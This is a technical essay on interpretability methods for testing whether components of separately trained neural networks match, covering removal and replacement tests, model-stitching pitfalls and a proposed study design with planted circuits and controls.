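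This test excludes components that are active on the right inputs but have little effect there, or a different effect. It doesn't distinguish between successive steps of one process, so it could still match a detector for female names in one network with the later step that favours "her" in the other.

Comparing neighbours should expose that mistake, because the detector's strongest outgoing link leads to the step that favours "her", while that step's strongest link leads towards the output. If $a$ and $b$ are a correct pair, the components that $a$ reads from and writes to should be partners of those that $b$ reads from and writes to. We need independent evidence for these partners, such as removal effects, because if we had matched all the components by their links, we would expect the links to agree anyway.

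Matching neighbours show that signals travel along corresponding routes, but the signals themselves could still differ. In both of the networks that find the larger number, the neuron takes $a$ and $b$ as inputs and feeds into the output. In one network it passes on the amount by which $b$ exceeds $a$, and in the other the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$. A diagram that left out the signs of the links would look the same for both.

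### Putting one network's component into the other

The next test is to delete $b$ from network B and put $a$ in its place. With the alignment maps described earlier, the edited weight matrix is

$$W_B'=W_B-U_bV_b^\top+s\,(Q_{\text{out}}U_a)(Q_{\text{in}}^{-\top}V_a)^\top.$$

The number $s$ adjusts the strength of the new piece. We set it using separate text, because the two networks may work with activations of different sizes. To score the replacement, let $D_{\text{delete}}$ be the divergence of B's predictions from the original after deleting $b$, and $D_{\text{swap}}$ the divergence after putting $a$ in the gap. Then

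$$R=1-\frac{D_{\text{swap}}}{D_{\text{delete}}}.$$

If the divergence is 0.40 with the gap and 0.06 with the replacement, $R$ is 0.85, so the replacement repairs most of the damage. An $R$ of 0 means the replacement does no better than leaving the gap, and a negative $R$ means it does worse. We should also try other components from network A, and a random piece of the same size. If one of those scores 0.80, $a$ is only a slightly better match than that alternative. Then we repeat the experiment in the other direction, putting $b$ into A.

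No published study seems to have done this with parameter components from separately trained networks. Vigouroux and Sharkey did something similar when they swapped write vectors between the numpy and pandas pieces, but both pieces were in the same network. The closest precedent between networks is model stitching, which transfers whole layers of activations.

To stitch network A into network B, we run an input through A's first $l$ layers, apply a simple map $T$, and feed the result into the rest of B:

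$$h(x)=B_{>l}\big(T(A_{\leq l}(x))\big).$$

Both networks stay frozen and only $T$ is trained. If the combined network is about as accurate as B alone, researchers usually conclude that A and B represent similar information at that layer.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion can be badly wrong. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, training and testing the stitch on the colour patches, which contained no digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

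Smith and colleagues also stitched a network trained on photographs into a birdsong classifier, just before its last layer. The combined network sorted photographs into classes with 88.4% accuracy, although the birdsong classifier scored only 78.0% on birdsong. In another test, they replaced the sending network with random vectors, one for each class, plus some noise. When they fed these vectors into the later layers of a photograph classifier, accuracy reached 97% to 100%. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8.

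A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose A represents red as $(1,0)$ and green as $(0,1)$, while B's later layers read $(0,5)$ as the digit 0 and $(5,0)$ as the digit 1. The map

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

sends every red patch to B's "0" and every green patch to B's "1". It needs only two separate clusters in A and somewhere in B to send them. Smith and colleagues think clustering of this kind largely explains their results. When they added more noise to the random vectors, so that the clusters were harder to separate, accuracy fell.

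Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another through a trained map, with high accuracy. They suspected that the map was producing different activations from those the receiving layer normally receives, but ones that gave similar results. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because there may be no suitable map or training may not have found it.

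This criticism applies in full to replacing one component if we train the alignment maps to make the replacement succeed, but it applies less if we fit the maps to ordinary activations and freeze them before the test.

Even a frozen map can hide a difference. Suppose every 0 in the fitting data is red and every 1 is green, and network A detects colour while network B detects shape. The fitted map sends A's colour direction to B's shape direction without error. If we move A's component into B, it will read shape and work perfectly, even on a green 0. The replacement can't reveal that A relied on colour, because the layers that detected the colour stayed behind in A. Comparing activations on green 0s would reveal it, because the map would predict the activations B produces for a 1. So we need to check the map on inputs where cues that usually occur together are separated.

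Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found a way to look for such differences without knowing the cues beforehand. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until network A's activations are almost the same as for the original. The new image keeps what affects A's activations and can lose everything else. They train the stitch on these images to reproduce B's responses to them, then test it on normal images. If B relies on something that doesn't affect A's activations, B's responses to the new images will poorly predict its responses to normal ones.

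Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a network that classified small photographs by a coloured pixel added to the images in each class. When they stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary photographs, the two looked highly similar in the deeper layers under the standard method, but under the new one their similarity quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their training seed kept more of their similarity. The new method has to train on B's responses rather than the correct labels. A can barely distinguish the new images from the originals, so training on the labels would give almost the same result as before. They tested only image classifiers and acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists to check their scores against.

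Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, objects that stitching goes in only one direction. A stitch may use activity in A that has no effect on A's own behaviour, and it has to produce only a few activations that B can use. Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that puts the information relevant to behaviour into the same coordinates. It then exchanges only those coordinates, within each network and between them:

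$$h_B'=Q_B^{-1}\big((I-M)\,Q_Bh_B+M\,Q_Ah_A\big).$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are activations from the two networks, and $M$ is a matrix that selects the coordinates to exchange. Suppose both networks count items, and A has reached five while B has reached three. After the exchange, B should continue from five and A from three. A map that only preserves ordinary accuracy would fail this test, because each network's behaviour must change to match the count it receives. The rotations are trained, so they need testing on fresh data. For parameter components, a similar experiment could transfer the inner activation of $a$ to $b$ and check that B behaves as if it had received A's input.

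A successful replacement in both directions, with a map that has passed these checks, is strong evidence that two particular networks share a part. But the match may still depend on something else they have in common, so the last test is to repeat the comparison with other training seeds, separate training text and a different architecture. A match that holds across all three changes can't be an accident of one seed, collection of text or architecture. Even then, the claim covers only the kinds of network tested. Trott points out that available models reflect research and commercial interests and aren't a representative sample of the models one could train.

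### One study design

A study should begin with networks whose shared parts are known. We could build each version of the larger-number circuit by hand, insert it into small transformers, and freeze it while the rest of each network trains. The circuit would read and write along different random directions in each network, so matching it across networks would require an alignment map.

Four networks would compute the larger of two numbers as $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and four would compute it as $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Another four would have tasks that don't require finding the larger number, and would contain neither circuit. Before decomposing the networks, we would delete the planted circuits to confirm that the networks use them, much as Makou and colleagues checked the two rules in their small transformers.

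This gives 12 pairs of networks with the same circuit. There are also 48 control pairs, 16 with different versions of the circuit and 32 in which only one network has it. The different versions are the harder controls because they do the same job. They would also catch a procedure that ignored the sign of the whole-piece score. The two neurons read opposite directions, so the pieces that feed them have a cosine of $-1$ once aligned, which such a procedure would report as a perfect match.

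The planted networks would set the thresholds. These values only illustrate what the researchers would need to write down:

| Test | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|
| Recurrence | Found in at least 3 of 4 decompositions of its network |
| New data and rivals | Each is the other's best match, at least 0.1 ahead of the runner-up |
| Removal | Cosine of at least 0.8 between the effects, with sizes within a factor of two |
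| Neighbours | At least half of the ten strongest links lead to matched components |
| Replacement | $R$ of at least 0.7 in both directions, and twice the best rival's score |

The researchers would then freeze the thresholds and try them on 12 new networks built in the same way. If the tests accepted 10 of the 12 true pairs and 1 of the 48 controls, the estimated miss rate would be 2 in 12 and the estimated false-positive rate 1 in 48. These estimates would be rough, because the 60 pairs come from only 12 networks and aren't independent.

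The main study would use ordinary language models. For each of two architectures, we could train six networks from different seeds, three on one collection of text and three on another with no documents in common. Decomposing each of the 12 networks with four seeds takes 48 runs, and gives a ceiling for every network. The 66 pairs of networks divide as follows:

| | Same text | Separate text |
|---|---|---|
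| Same architecture | 12 pairs | 18 pairs |
| Different architectures | 18 pairs | 18 pairs |

Before comparing any networks, the researchers would choose perhaps 20 components from a separate reference network. Some of these should depend on context, since a detector for one common word is likely to recur anyway. For each component, the researchers would state what it does, which texts to test it on, and whether the unit is a single piece or a cluster. Without this list, a study that searched thousands of components could report only the few that happened to pass. The researchers would run the same procedure on networks with random weights as a further control.

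### Three possible results

If one component passed in most pairs of all four kinds, at about the same rate as the planted circuit, the researchers could say that networks of these two designs, trained on this kind of text, share a building block in the sense of interchangeable parts. They couldn't say that every language model contains it, or that the weights are equal. If it passed only between networks of the same architecture, the claim would apply only to that architecture. If it passed only between networks trained on the same text, the shared text might explain the match.

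A component might instead pass the removal test and fail the replacement test. For example, deleting either partner makes "her" less likely by a similar amount, but $R$ is only 0.1. A bad alignment map could also cause this, so it matters whether other components pass the replacement test with the same map. If they do, the networks share a role but probably fill it with different parts. Someone could then use one network to predict which behaviour a deletion would damage in the other, but shouldn't expect a weight edit made in one to work in the other.

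The study might also find no component that matches better than the controls do. If the procedure found most of the planted circuits, and the components recurred each time the same network was decomposed, this would be evidence against shared parts at the chosen unit. The networks could still share larger circuits that they divide up differently. But if the procedure missed the planted circuits, or the components changed with every decomposition, the result would not be evidence for or against sharing.
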